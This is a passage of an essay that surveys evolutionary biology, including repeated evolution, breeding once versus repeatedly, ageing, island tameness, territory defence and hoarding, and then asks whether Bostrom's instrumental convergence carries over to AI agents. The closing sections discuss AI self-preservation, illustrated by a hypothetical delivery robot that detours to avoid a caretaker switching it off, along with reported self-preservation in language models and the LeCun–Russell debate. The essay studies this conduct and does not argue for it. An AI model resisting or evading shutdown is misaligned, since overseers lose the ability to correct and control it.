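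The new ability required four mutations. The New York Times (2012) reported Meyer's estimate that the odds of all four arising at once were about one in a thousand trillion trillion. Yet the virus acquired them repeatedly within weeks, because they did not have to arise together. Natural selection favoured mutations that improved infection through LamB, and these brought the virus closer to infecting through OmpF. The evolution of citrate use lacked such a reliable series of useful steps.

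Whether the virus completed the series depended on the bacteria. It evolved the new ability after the bacteria had begun to make less LamB, which made them harder to infect by the old route. In some flasks, other mutations in the bacteria kept the virus from gaining the ability. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* later revised the order of events. The virus first became better at infecting through LamB, which selected for resistance in the bacteria. That resistance then changed which viral mutations were beneficial, and favoured the switch to OmpF only in viruses that already had some of the earlier mutations.

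The flasks were identical only at the beginning. Once the bacteria had evolved differently, the viruses were in different environments, so part of what looks like chance in the success rate of 24 in 96 was the viruses' response to their hosts. Researchers testing whether a trait repeats in "the same environment" therefore need to check that the other organisms are the same too, and that they stay the same.

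### Lizards and sticklebacks

Natural cases cover far more time than experiments, but researchers have less control over them. *Anolis* lizards live throughout the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico), and on each island different species specialise in different parts of the vegetation. Species that run on the lower parts of tree trunks have long legs, while those that creep along twigs have short ones. Biologists recognise six of these types, each with its own body shape and habits. In 1998, Losos and colleagues used DNA to reconstruct how the species were related. They found that lizards of the same type on different islands were generally not close relatives, so most of the types had evolved several times.

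Experimental evidence supports the idea that perch width explains leg length. Blount and colleagues report that lizards confined to narrow perches evolved shorter limbs. Losos describes a similar experiment on colour, in which the biologist John Endler moved guppies from pools with predators to pools without them. The fish soon became more colourful, as Endler had predicted.

The lizard pattern has gaps. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six types, but Puerto Rico has no trunk specialist, and Jamaica lacks both that type and the grass-and-bush type. Cuba also has large, slow anoles that crush snails with blunt teeth and have no counterpart on the other islands. On the mainland of Central and South America, many anoles do not fit any of the six types. The mainland has different predators and competitors, so its lizards may face different problems. Some also belong to different branches of the family,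 which makes it hard to separate the effects of environment from those of history.

Threespine sticklebacks, small fish from the sea, colonised many Canadian lakes within the last 12,000 years, and freshwater populations have repeatedly lost much of their bony armour. *Contrasting Effects of Environment and Genetics Generate a Continuum of Parallel Evolution* (Stuart et al., 2017) compared 16 places where one population lives in a lake and another in an adjoining stream. If "lake" and "stream" fully described the environments, the lake and stream fish should differ in the same way in all 16.

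To measure this, the researchers treated the difference between the lake fish and the stream fish in each pair as an arrow with one dimension for every trait. The angle θ between the arrows **a** and **b** for two pairs shows how similar their evolution was:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

An angle of 0° means the two pairs diverged in exactly the same direction, and 90° means their directions had nothing in common. Suppose the stream fish in one pair are deeper-bodied by one unit and have one unit fewer gill rakers (the comb-like structures that strain food from water), while in another pair the only difference is that the stream fish are deeper-bodied by one unit. The arrows are then (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the angle between them is 45°.

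The direction of change varied considerably among the 16 pairs. When Stuart and colleagues represented the environmental differences by arrows in the same way, they found that pairs with more similar environmental differences had also evolved in more similar directions. The regions of the genome that selection had probably affected were also more alike in those pairs. The size of the difference between lake and stream fish depended instead on how much they interbred. It was smaller where more fish moved between the two habitats and interbred, because this mixes their genes.

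Evolution therefore sometimes seemed not to repeat itself because the environment had not been described precisely enough. An observer who knew only that one population lived in a lake and the other in a stream would have attributed some differences to chance that the environment helped to explain. The evidence is correlational, so an unmeasured factor could contribute, but this is one of the few natural cases in which researchers measured how similar the environments were instead of assuming it.

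Environment alone does not explain how sticklebacks evolved. A few Canadian lakes contain two kinds that do not interbreed, one feeding on the bottom and one in open water. The biologist J. D. McPhail found no environmental difference between these lakes and the many that have only one kind. According to Blount, McPhail later identified the lakes with two kinds as the ones that the sea had flooded a second time, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first flood. The second flood probably brought a new wave of marine fish. Genetic evidence is consistent with this, so two kinds seem to have arisen reliably in the lakes that flooded twice.

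### How often the same genes are involved

Many freshwater sticklebacks lost their armour through the same version of one gene, *Eda*, which they had inherited from their marine ancestors. New populations did not have to wait for the mutation because some of their founders already carried it. The lakes are therefore separate trials of whether natural selection favours less armour in fresh water, but not of whether the variation needed to lose it will arise.

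In *The Probability of Genetic Parallelism and Convergence in Natural Populations*, Conte and colleagues (2012) used published cases to estimate how often the same genes are responsible when separate populations or species evolve the same trait. The average probability of gene reuse was about 32% in studies that crossed organisms and mapped the genes involved, and about 55% in studies that examined candidate genes. The second figure is probably inflated, because researchers usually choose candidate genes that they already suspect are involved.

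The probability fell from about 80% for the most closely related populations to between 10% and 40% for the most distant. These figures cover only traits that evolved more than once, so they do not measure how often a lineage in a given environment would evolve such a trait.

### Conditions that make repetition more likely

These studies suggest that five conditions favour repetition: similar selective environments, strong selection, few workable solutions, close ancestry and a broad description of the function. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

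There is good evidence that evolution is more likely to repeat itself in similar selective environments. Besides the sticklebacks, Blount and colleagues cite C4 and CAM, two modified forms of photosynthesis that reduce water loss. Each has evolved many times, almost always in lineages that now live in dry or fairly dry places. The lambda experiment shows that the outcome can also depend on which other organisms are present. But the 11 populations that never used citrate show that a shared environment is not enough. It is also hard to tell in advance which similarities matter. New Zealand has forests and grassland like other countries, but it had no native land mammals except bats, and its birds evolved into forms found almost nowhere else, such as kiwis and flightless parrots.

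The evidence that strong selection makes repetition more likely is less direct. In the maltose experiment, fitness converged more than cell size, which was less strongly linked to success. *E. coli* also evolved citrate use again in a later study, but only when researchers selected for it intensely and for a long time. None of these experiments varied the strength of selection while keeping everything else the same. Strong selection for one trait can also hinder another, as selection for growth on glucose hindered citrate use. It makes repetition more likely for the trait it favours at the time, but may make it less likely for other useful traits.

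T3, another virus that infects *E. coli*, provides a clear example of evolution with few workable solutions. According to *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, the bacteria became resistant by disabling an enzyme, which altered the molecule the virus attaches to. Many mutations can disable an enzyme, so different populations evolved different mutations in the same genes. The virus had to change its attachment protein in a specific way to fit the altered molecule, and its evolution was more repeatable, down to individual letters of its DNA. In this case, the mechanism explains why the virus had fewer options. In most other cases, biologists infer that there were few good solutions because the same one kept evolving, and Blount and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning can be circular.

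In laboratory experiments, populations founded by the same ancestor evolve in similar ways more often than populations founded by different ones, though Blount and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative. In nature, closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives. But close relatives also tend to use their surroundings in similar ways, so the natural pattern may partly reflect similar selection as well as shared genes. Ancestry can also restrict what evolves. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, report that history limited how far *E. coli* populations diversified.

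Repetition is easier to find when the function is described broadly, almost by definition. The experiments fit this pattern, showing more repetition in fitness than in traits and more in genes than in exact mutations. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* uses the term functional redundancy for different traits that serve the same function, and counts these as repeated evolution. For example, the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and dig them out. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Someone who knew only that an animal extracts grubs from wood could predict that it has one tool for digging and another for reaching inside, but would need to know its ancestry to guess what those tools are.

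## When organisms protect themselves and gather resources, and when they do not

In natural selection, staying alive and finding food matter only as far as they lead to descendants, so for an evolving lineage both are means, as they are for Bostrom's agents. Both also have drawbacks, because energy that goes into a tougher body cannot go into eggs, and an animal hiding from a hawk isn't feeding or courting. Biologists who study life histories, meaning the timing of growth, breeding and death, have worked out in some detail when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

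### Breeding once and dying

Sockeye salmon breed once and die, while maple trees produce seeds year after year. In 1954, the ecologist Lamont Cole compared these two ways of life and found that surviving to breed again adds surprisingly little to a population's growth. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) quotes his conclusion that for an annual species, switching to a perennial life would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size". *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a teaching exercise, gives an example. A population of plants that each produce 11 offspring and then die grows exactly as fast as a population of plants that each produce 10 offspring a year and live for ever, because either way one plant becomes 11 within a year. Producing one more seed should be much easier than living for ever, so Cole wondered why any plant lives for more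 than a year.

His calculation assumed that every seed survives. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, dropped that assumption. Let *Y* be the chance that a newborn survives its first year and starts to breed, and *P* the chance that an adult survives from one year to the next. An annual plant with *B*ₐ offspring leaves *B*ₐ*Y* adults the following year. A perennial with *B*ₚ offspring leaves *B*ₚ*Y* adults, plus itself if it survives, which makes *B*ₚ*Y* + *P* on average. The two do equally well when

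*B*ₐ = *B*ₚ + *P*/*Y*.

A plant that breeds once and dies therefore needs *P*/*Y* extra offspring to make up for its death. In Cole's case both chances were 1, so one extra was enough. If 80% of adults but only 10% of newborns survive the year, it needs eight extra. A perennial with 10 offspring then leaves 1.8 adults on average, counting itself, and an annual needs 18 offspring to match it. If only 10% of adults but half of newborns survive, 0.2 of an extra offspring makes up for the plant's death. *Life history strategies*, a set of ecology notes, gives a more extreme example, in which one newborn in a thousand survives and the annual needs 800 extra. Gleeson (1987), in *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*, interprets the formula in terms of each individual's worth to future generations. Where one newborn in ten survives, an adult is worth ten newborns, so a parent benefits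 from looking after itself.

The formula gives the price of dying, but not whether an organism can afford it. That depends on how many more offspring it can produce by giving up on survival. In the teaching exercise, an organism puts a share *E* of its energy into breeding, and its chance of survival falls from *P* to *P*(1 − *E*ᶻ), where a low *z* means that even moderate breeding effort is dangerous. Suppose that an all-out effort would produce one offspring that survives to breed, and that *z* is 2. The population then grows each year by a factor of

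λ = *E* + *P*(1 − *E*²).

With *P* = 0.9, an organism does best by putting about 56% of its energy into breeding, which gives λ = 1.18, compared with 1 if it puts in everything. When *P* is 0.5 or lower, it does best by putting all its energy into a single attempt. But if breeding hardly affects survival until the effort is almost total (*z* = 20), an organism with *P* = 0.4 still does best by holding back about a tenth of its energy. The same danger can therefore favour all-out breeding in one species and some self-preservation in another.

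Adult survival is also more valuable when conditions for the young are unpredictable. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, 2026) describes an early model in which surviving adults carry a lineage through years when all the young die. In the earlier example, the annual with 18 offspring and the perennial with 10 are equally successful when newborn survival is constant at 10%. If newborn survival instead alternates between 19% and 1%, which has the same average, the annual multiplies by 3.42 in a good year and 0.18 in a bad one, so its numbers fall by 38% every two years. The perennial multiplies by 2.7 in a good year and 0.9 in a bad one, so its numbers more than double over the same period.

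Fisher and Salguero-Gómez found reports of breeding only once in a lifetime for about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5%. This figure excludes short-lived animals that breed several times within a single season and then die. Breeding once has still evolved repeatedly in animals, at least three times in female earwigs and at least seven times in male spiders. It is more widespread in plants, and Hughes lists species that do it in more than half of the orders of flowering plants.

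The animal evidence mostly fits Charnov and Schaffer's answer. Pacific salmon that breed once make long, exhausting journeys from the sea, which few would survive a second time, while their freshwater relatives travel less and breed repeatedly. The species that die after breeding use more than 70% of their energy reserves to breed, and the others use less than 60%. Death after breeding evolved only once among female salmon and their relatives, so the contrast between species is a single case, which proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from a comparison of 363 populations, which linked breeding once to high outside mortality and to eggs so large that producing them greatly reduces the mother's chance of survival. In earwigs, the change to a single clutch accompanied moves from the tropics into temperate and then subalpine climates, where a mother is unlikely to live until the next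 season. The young of one Japanese mountain species eat their mother, and survive poorly if researchers prevent it.

Heavy investment in young does not lead to early death if adults are otherwise safe. An Antarctic sea star broods its young for months without eating and needs two years to recover, yet it breeds again because few adults die in the meantime.

The males of some Australian marsupials fit the formula less well. Male antechinuses, which look like mice and eat insects, mate for a few days at about 11 months old, and all of them die within about three weeks. Only castrated males can survive. Females share the same nests and home ranges and can live for two years, so outside danger is unlikely to explain the males' deaths. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez attribute the deaths to competition between males. Females mate with several partners, and males try to block rivals by copulating for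 12 to 14 hours at a time. The behaviour of other males makes self-preservation a poor strategy, since the dominant males father more of the young and die fastest.

### Danger and ageing

Organisms also differ in how well they maintain their bodies as they age. In 1957, the evolutionary biologist George Williams predicted that "low adult death rates should be associated with low rates of senescence" (quoted in Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018, *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*). Senescence is the decline of the body with age. If a predator will probably eat an animal within a year, a body built to last ten years seems a waste of energy. Later biologists usually stated the prediction in terms of extrinsic mortality, which *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* defines as a risk of death that does not depend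 on the organism's strategy.

Many comparisons fit the prediction. Birds and bats, which can fly away from danger, live longer than ground-living mammals of the same size. *The evolution of ageing*, a 2024 review, adds that tortoise shells, life in trees and life underground tend to go with long lives. Opossums on an island with few predators age more slowly than those on the mainland.

Guppies provided a closer test, because the same species lives with many predators in some streams and few in others. Guppies from the dangerous streams mature earlier and put more into reproduction, as life-history theory predicts. *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies* (Reznick, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) compared aging in fish descended from both kinds of population. The guppies from dangerous streams did not start dying of old age or declining in reproduction any earlier,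 but their swimming deteriorated sooner. Reznick told Susan Milius of Science News that "the classical theory is incomplete."

Theorists had already found a gap in Williams's argument. De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, explain it with an imaginary bat and mouse that each have five young at a time. The mouse has a 20% chance of surviving to each breeding attempt and the bat has a 60% chance. If each could evolve to breed twice instead of once, the bat's expected lifetime number of offspring would rise by 60% and the mouse's by only 20%, so the safer animal seems to gain more from a durable body. But if nothing limits their numbers, the bats also multiply three times as fast, so a bat born a year later joins a much larger population and its descendants will always make up a smaller share of it. Breeding twice raises the mouse's yearly growth factor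 from 1 to 1.17 and the bat's from 3 to 3.51, so both gain 17% despite the difference in danger.

*Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis* (Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown, 2019) shows that this is true in general. Offspring born to parents of age *x* contribute to fitness in proportion to *l*ₓe⁻ʳˣ, where *l*ₓ is the chance of living to that age and *r* is the rate of population growth. Suppose a new danger adds the same amount *m* to the death rate at every age. Fewer individuals then reach age *x*, which multiplies *l*ₓ by e⁻ᵐˣ. The danger also reduces *r* by *m*, which multiplies e⁻ʳˣ by eᵐˣ and exactly cancels the first change.

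Real populations cannot grow without limit, so the outcome depends on what limits them. De Vries and colleagues simulated competition between an ageless type with fewer young and a type that ages but has more, under ten kinds of crowding. When crowding reduced survival equally at all ages, outside danger again had no effect. When crowding reduced the number of young or stopped them from settling, danger favoured the type that ages, as Williams predicted. When crowding killed mainly adults, danger favoured the ageless type. In that case, as danger rises, predators that kill at random cause a larger share of deaths and crowding a smaller one, so an older animal's prospects are closer to those of a young one.

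Moorad and colleagues therefore reinterpret the comparisons between species, arguing that flight, shells and poison should favour a longer life if they protect adults more than juveniles. African killifish live in pools that dry up, which kills the adults but not their dormant eggs, and fish from pools that dry up sooner age faster. These examples suggest that the total danger matters less than which ages it affects. This is hard to check in the guppies because nobody knows how crowding affects the older fish in each stream.

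Self-protection also depends on whether a body in good condition can escape the danger. Where bears kill many salmon and pick out the deteriorating ones, the salmon evolve to deteriorate more slowly. Selecting laboratory roundworms for surviving heat also lengthened their lives. Strictly, these deaths are not extrinsic, because an animal in better condition could have avoided them. Organisms gain nothing by investing in avoiding a danger that none of them can avoid, just as the delivery robot gained nothing by dodging when the caretaker cut the power to the whole building.

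### Islands without predators

Defences have drawbacks even when no predator attacks. A lizard that runs into a crevice stops feeding and cools down. If defences persist only where they are useful, they should weaken on islands that predators never reached. *What Need for Speed?*, a 2025 study, found that lizards from islands missing some types of predator sprint more slowly than other lizards.

Charles Darwin noticed how tame island animals were, but there had been few tests of the idea, the behavioural biologist Dan Blumstein told Scientific American. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) tested it using flight initiation distance, which is how close a person can get before the animal runs away. The study compared earlier measurements from 66 lizard species on five continents, according to Reptiles Magazine. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did,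 and those on more remote islands, which tend to have fewer predators, let people come closest.

Living on an island is only a rough indicator of safety, and studies of predation itself are more informative. In the Balearic Islands, Cooper and Pérez-Mellado studied many populations of two closely related lizard species and found that flight distance increased with predation pressure. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that is more defensive than its mainland relatives. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and a nearby peninsula, and 58% of the island lizards escaped, compared with 14% on the peninsula. Cats had lived on some of the islands, but never on the one island where the lizards did not follow the pattern. The paper also mentions overcollection of specimens by people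 as a possible cause. If either explanation is right, these lizards are wary because their islands are dangerous.

Flight is a defence that takes a lot of energy, because the muscles that power it are large. *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (Wright et al., 2016) found that, among island birds that can still fly, populations on small islands had evolved smaller flight muscles and longer legs, and that these changes were greater on islands with fewer predator species. A newer study by Raquel Ponti and colleagues compared almost 800 pairs of island and mainland species. The island birds tended to have longer legs and rounder wings, according to Rare Bird Alert's *How Living on Islands Changes Bird Shape Around the World*.

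Wright told National Geographic, in *On islands even flying birds are edging towards flightlessness*, that none of the species she had examined was close to losing flight. According to *A new island rule for birds*, by Wright, Steadman and colleagues, birds lose flight completely only where there are no predators on the ground and they can find food without flying. Where both conditions held, island birds lost flight at least a thousand times. Many of these birds were rails, a family that lives mostly on the ground, so the losses are not a thousand independent trials. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* notes that penguins lost the ability to fly but kept large flight muscles because they use their wings to swim. A trait that began as a defence can therefore persist without predators if it has another use.

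Losing a defence can be disastrous if the environment changes back. The native lizard *Podarcis lilfordi* died out on the main island of Menorca after people introduced predators, and now survives only on the surrounding islets. *From tameness to wariness* (Mencía, Ortega and Pérez-Mellado, 2017) suggests that the lizard's tameness may explain why it died out there. An estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have happened on islands. Natural selection removed defences that were useless at the time, regardless of whether cats and rats would arrive later.

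### Dying for relatives

A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen. Here self-preservation conflicts with reproduction even more directly than in the salmon, since the worker leaves no offspring in return for her death. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how natural selection could favour this. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if it helps enough of them to breed. Hamilton's rule states the condition as

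*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the animal gives up, *b* is the number of additional offspring its relatives raise as a result, and *r* is how closely it is related to them. For full siblings in most animals, *r* is 0.5.

Suppose an animal could expect to raise two young if it stayed alive. Natural selection would favor dying for its full siblings only if they then raised more than four additional young between them, which few situations allow. A honeybee worker has far less to lose because she rarely produces young of her own. Suppose her expected number of offspring is 0.02 and the colony's young queens are her half-sisters, with *r* = 0.25. Selection then favors her death if it adds more than 0.08 to the number of young the queens can expect, which driving a bear away from the nest could easily do.

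Hamilton also pointed out that in bees, wasps and ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs, which makes full sisters unusually close relatives, with *r* = 0.75. This cannot fully explain sterile workers, because a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, so her average relatedness to a brood with equal numbers of each sex is still 0.5. Termites also have sterile workers, despite ordinary inheritance. How little the worker loses and how much the colony gains matter at least as much as the value of *r*.

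The rule also works only if some carriers of the gene do not sacrifice themselves. A gene that made every carrier die before breeding would disappear at once, however many siblings they saved. Honeybees avoid this because queens and workers develop from the same kind of egg, and the larva's diet determines which it becomes. The workers die for the nest while the queen stays inside and lays eggs. Moorad and colleagues note that the reproductive members of insect colonies can live a hundred times as long as the others. The same genes can therefore produce a very long-lived body or a disposable one, depending on whether that individual will breed.

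Hover wasps show the same effect among individuals that could all become breeders. The females in a nest queue to breed, and the next in line takes over when the dominant female dies. Jeremy Field and colleagues reported in 2006 that helpers near the front of the queue worked less. Most of that work is foraging, which is dangerous. When the researchers moved helpers up the queue by removing those ahead of them, the promoted wasps then worked less. Their relatives needed as much food as before, but the helpers were now closer to breeding and had more to lose by dying.

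### When a food supply is worth defending

Living on an island can make animals both less cautious and more competitive. *The blue lizard spandrel and the island syndrome* compared lizards on an Italian island with lizards on the nearby mainland. The island lizards threatened or attacked one another 1.95 times an hour, compared with 1.05 times on the mainland, and they ate more. *How to behave when marooned*, a 2022 review, reports that island kangaroos and wallabies are less wary and spend more time feeding than those on the Australian mainland. Time spent on self-protection can't be spent gathering resources, so an environment that favours less of one can favour more of the other.

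An animal can gather food without keeping others away from it. In 1964, the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed that animals defend a resource only where it is "economically defendable", meaning that they gain more from exclusive use than they lose by keeping rivals out. Many seabirds fight over the few square feet around their nests but do not defend the sea where they fish, because the fish move over too large an area for any bird to keep others away.

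In a 1975 study, Frank Gill and Larry Wolf examined how much energy golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya use and save by defending the flowers whose nectar they drink. They estimated that a bird uses about 400 calories an hour when perching, 1,000 when feeding and 3,000 when chasing intruders. A sunbird needs about four hours of feeding a day if each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, but only 2.7 hours if each holds 3 microlitres. Keeping rivals from emptying the flowers could raise the amount from 2 to 3 microlitres.

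A territory owner in this situation saves 1.3 hours of feeding and can perch instead, which uses 600 fewer calories an hour, for a saving of 780 calories. Gill and Wolf's birds spent 0.28 hours a day on defence, which uses 2,600 more calories an hour than perching, or 728 calories in total. The net gain was only 52 calories. If more intruders had raised the time spent on defence from 17 minutes a day to more than 18, the birds would have done better to let them feed.

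Defence can also stop being worthwhile when food becomes more plentiful. If the flowers already hold 4 microlitres, and defence would raise this to 6, feeding time falls only from 2 hours to 1 hour and 20 minutes. The bird saves 400 calories but uses 728 chasing intruders. Defence may not be worthwhile when nectar is very scarce either, because even exclusive access to the flowers would not feed the bird adequately. Lynn Carpenter and Richard MacMillen tested this in 1976 with the ʻiʻiwi, a Hawaiian honeycreeper that also feeds on nectar. The birds defended territories when flowers were moderately abundant, and stopped when there were very few or very many.

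Most of the sunbirds also defended only about enough flowers to feed one bird for a day, rather than as many as they could. Their territories varied enormously in area but held similar numbers of flowers. A territory with more flowers would have produced more nectar than the owner could use and attracted more intruders.

### How much food is enough

In 1971 the ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished between time minimisers and energy maximisers, which explains why some animals stop gathering food once they have enough. A time minimiser needs a certain amount of energy and gains more from spare time than from extra food. An energy maximiser can turn extra food into more offspring, so it gathers as much as it can in the time available.

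Time minimisers and energy maximisers behave differently when food becomes easier to find. Suppose an animal needs 40 kilojoules a day, can feed for up to eight hours, and finds 10 kilojoules an hour. A time minimiser stops after four hours, when it has the 40 kilojoules it needs, and an energy maximiser feeds for all eight and collects 80. If food becomes plentiful enough to double the hourly rate, the time minimiser stops after two hours with the same 40 kilojoules, while the energy maximiser still feeds for eight hours and collects 160.

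How much an animal gathers depends on whether it can convert a surplus into offspring. Schoener expected females to be energy maximisers more often than males, because eggs and milk take a lot of energy, while a male may have more young by looking for mates than by gathering more food. An animal can also be an energy maximiser at one stage of its life and not at another. A growing animal may be able to use nearly everything it can eat, but an adult outside the breeding season may have little use for food beyond what it needs to stay alive.

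Mayflies feed under water for months or years when young, but adults have no working gut or mouthparts. They live for only a few days and use stored energy to mate and lay eggs. Feeding would take time from breeding, and living longer would add few offspring. Pacific salmon similarly stop feeding on their way upstream to spawn, and male antechinuses keep mating without stopping to eat.

### Storing food for later

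Hoarding is the closest that animals come to the open-ended accumulation in Bostrom's examples. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. Storing a seed pays if

*qw* > *u* + *k*,

where *q* is the chance of recovering it, *w* is what it will be worth later, *u* is what it would be worth if the bird ate it now, and *k* is the cost of hiding it. Suppose that a seed is worth 1 unit in autumn and 4 in a hungry January, and that hiding it costs 0.2. Storing pays if the bird has more than a 30% chance of getting it back. In a place where food is just as easy to find in January, *w* is also 1, and storing cannot pay even if the bird finds every seed.

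Other animals reduce *q* by stealing. Malte Andersson and John Krebs showed in 1978 that hoarding in a group can evolve only if the animal that stored the food is more likely than the others to recover it. Suppose ten birds share a wood and together find 90% of the hidden seeds. If all ten are equally likely to find any given seed, the bird that hid it has a 9% chance. A bird that never stores anything then does better, because it eats its own seeds and also looks for everyone else's. If the hoarder remembers the place and recovers half of its seeds, storing is the better strategy again. Good spatial memory, secret hiding places and a defended store can all make a hoarder more likely than others to recover its food.

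Differences within a species support the idea that harsh winters favour hoarding. Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton (2002) caught black-capped chickadees in Alaska and Colorado and kept them under the same laboratory conditions. The Alaskan birds stored more food and were better at finding it again. They also had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain that birds use to remember places. Because the birds were kept in the same conditions, these differences are less likely to be a response to the weather at the time, although the birds' different earlier lives could still have contributed.

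Animals can also store energy as body fat, which no rival can steal but which slows a small bird's takeoff. Andrew Gosler and colleagues (1995) examined the weights of great tits in an English wood over several decades. The birds were heavier after pesticides wiped out the local sparrowhawks, which hunt them, and became lighter again when the hawks returned. Extra fat protected the birds against starvation, but it was worth carrying only when they did not need to escape from hawks.

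## Whether the evolutionary lessons carry over to artificial agents

Organisms protect themselves where doing so leaves more descendants, and often lose their defences where it doesn't. Applying this to AI requires three premises:

- A trait that evolves repeatedly reveals a stable link between a kind of problem and its solution.
- Artificial agents face problems of the same kind.
- The process that produces their behaviour finds such solutions.

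If all of these are true, artificial agents should protect themselves and gather resources in roughly the conditions where organisms do.

Similar problems fairly reliably lead to similar solutions, but only under certain conditions. Danger leads some salmon to put all their energy into one brood, but where bears catch the weak, it leads salmon to stay in good condition for longer. In both cases, the result depends on how much an organism could still achieve by surviving, compared with what it gives up to survive. The same comparison might apply to machines, even if no particular trait does.

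It is less clear that AI systems face the same kind of problem. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) points out that they don't inevitably die, have no drive to reproduce and need not compete for mates. They have nothing like the division between a mortal body and the genes it passes on, so a salmon's choice between its own survival and its eggs has no exact counterpart in software. But an artificial agent can still be stopped before it finishes its work or run short of money or computing power, and other agents may want the same resources. The delivery robot made the same kind of comparison as the salmon, but counted parcels instead of offspring, when it weighed those it would lose by dodging the caretaker against those it would lose by stopping.

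Estep also doubts that current language models have a final goal to protect, because they serve the passing goals of millions of users. This weakens the case for expecting them to protect themselves, but doesn't remove it. An agent with a single task still has a reason to keep running until the task is finished, though not afterwards. It also loses less by being stopped when the task is short.

Estep observes that companies guard their models against theft and attack, and obtain the chips, energy and capital to run them. An agent that is already protected and supplied has little to gain by doing the same for itself, unless its goal conflicts with what the company wants.

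### One standard of success, many environments

The main disanalogy is that the biological record covers many environments but only one goal, reproduction, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about many final goals as well as many environments. The biological record therefore can't show how the usefulness of survival changes when the goal is to play chess or prove theorems.

Evolution also selects for reproduction, which is an unusual standard because an animal has to survive at least until it breeds. The fact that nearly all animals avoid danger is therefore weak evidence about agents that can achieve their goals without surviving long. The exceptions are more informative, because if animals in some environments give up self-preservation even though reproduction requires some survival, agents whose goals require none could easily do the same.

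Domestication comes closest to showing what selection for a different goal produces, because breeders replace nature's standard with their own. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and others for aggression, so these traits vary with what the breeder wants. But dogs also inherited hunger and fear from wolves, so the traits that all breeds share may come from their ancestry rather than from being useful for every breeder's purpose.

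### Selection, planning and training

*Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the conventional view that natural selection favours traits that were fit in past environments. Whether selection can in any sense anticipate new environments is an open question. The tame lizards of Menorca had no defence ready when predators arrived, whereas an agent that plans can respond to a threat it has never met. Such an agent can also stop protecting itself as soon as it learns that a copy will take over.

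Planning should therefore tie behaviour more closely to the environment than natural selection does, or at least to what the agent believes about it. For example, a robot that doesn't know about the copy at the depot will still avoid the caretaker.

Training is a third process. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. During training, a program measures the network's error *L* on some examples and calculates how *L* would change if each weight *w* rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

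*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, compare it to selection from a large initial pool of random weight patterns, in which training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. But they add that the process has no means of generating fresh variation on top of what the network has learned, whereas evolution does so in every generation. Nor does gradient descent plan, since each step depends only on the current error and not on what the network will face later.

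The way designs change from one AI system to the next resembles evolution more closely than training does. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, compares most machine learning to what an animal learns in its lifetime, and treats the succession of research papers and software as the main equivalent of evolution.

A trained model might protect itself for several reasons. Training may have rewarded behaviour that kept it running. It may be imitating human writing, which is how Estep explains the reported cases of self-preservation in language models. Or it may work out during a task that it can't finish if someone stops it. Only the last is instrumental convergence as Bostrom describes it, and self-preservation of that kind should also change fastest when the environment changes.

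Training can give the delivery robot habits that don't suit the building it later works in. Suppose engineers train it on thousands of simulated days, and on some of them a caretaker switches it off with 30 parcels left unless it takes the detour. The robot can't tell in advance which days these will be. The detour always lets it deliver 25 of the 30 parcels, while the direct route lets it deliver all 30 on days without the caretaker and none on the others. If the caretaker comes on 20% of days, the direct route averages 24 parcels, so training favours the detour. If the caretaker comes on 10% of days, the direct route averages 27 and is better. A robot trained at the higher rate might keep taking the detour in a building with no caretaker, and deliver five fewer parcels a day than a planner that knew the building and took the direct route.

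### Selection among AI systems

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI has no reason to want power. They wrote that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through that process. They also argued that intelligence by itself does not produce a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

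The article started a public argument, which is reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that an agent with no built-in survival instinct, built only to fetch coffee, could protect itself as part of the best way to do so. He called this "a simple mathematical observation", according to the French-language site Parlons Futur.

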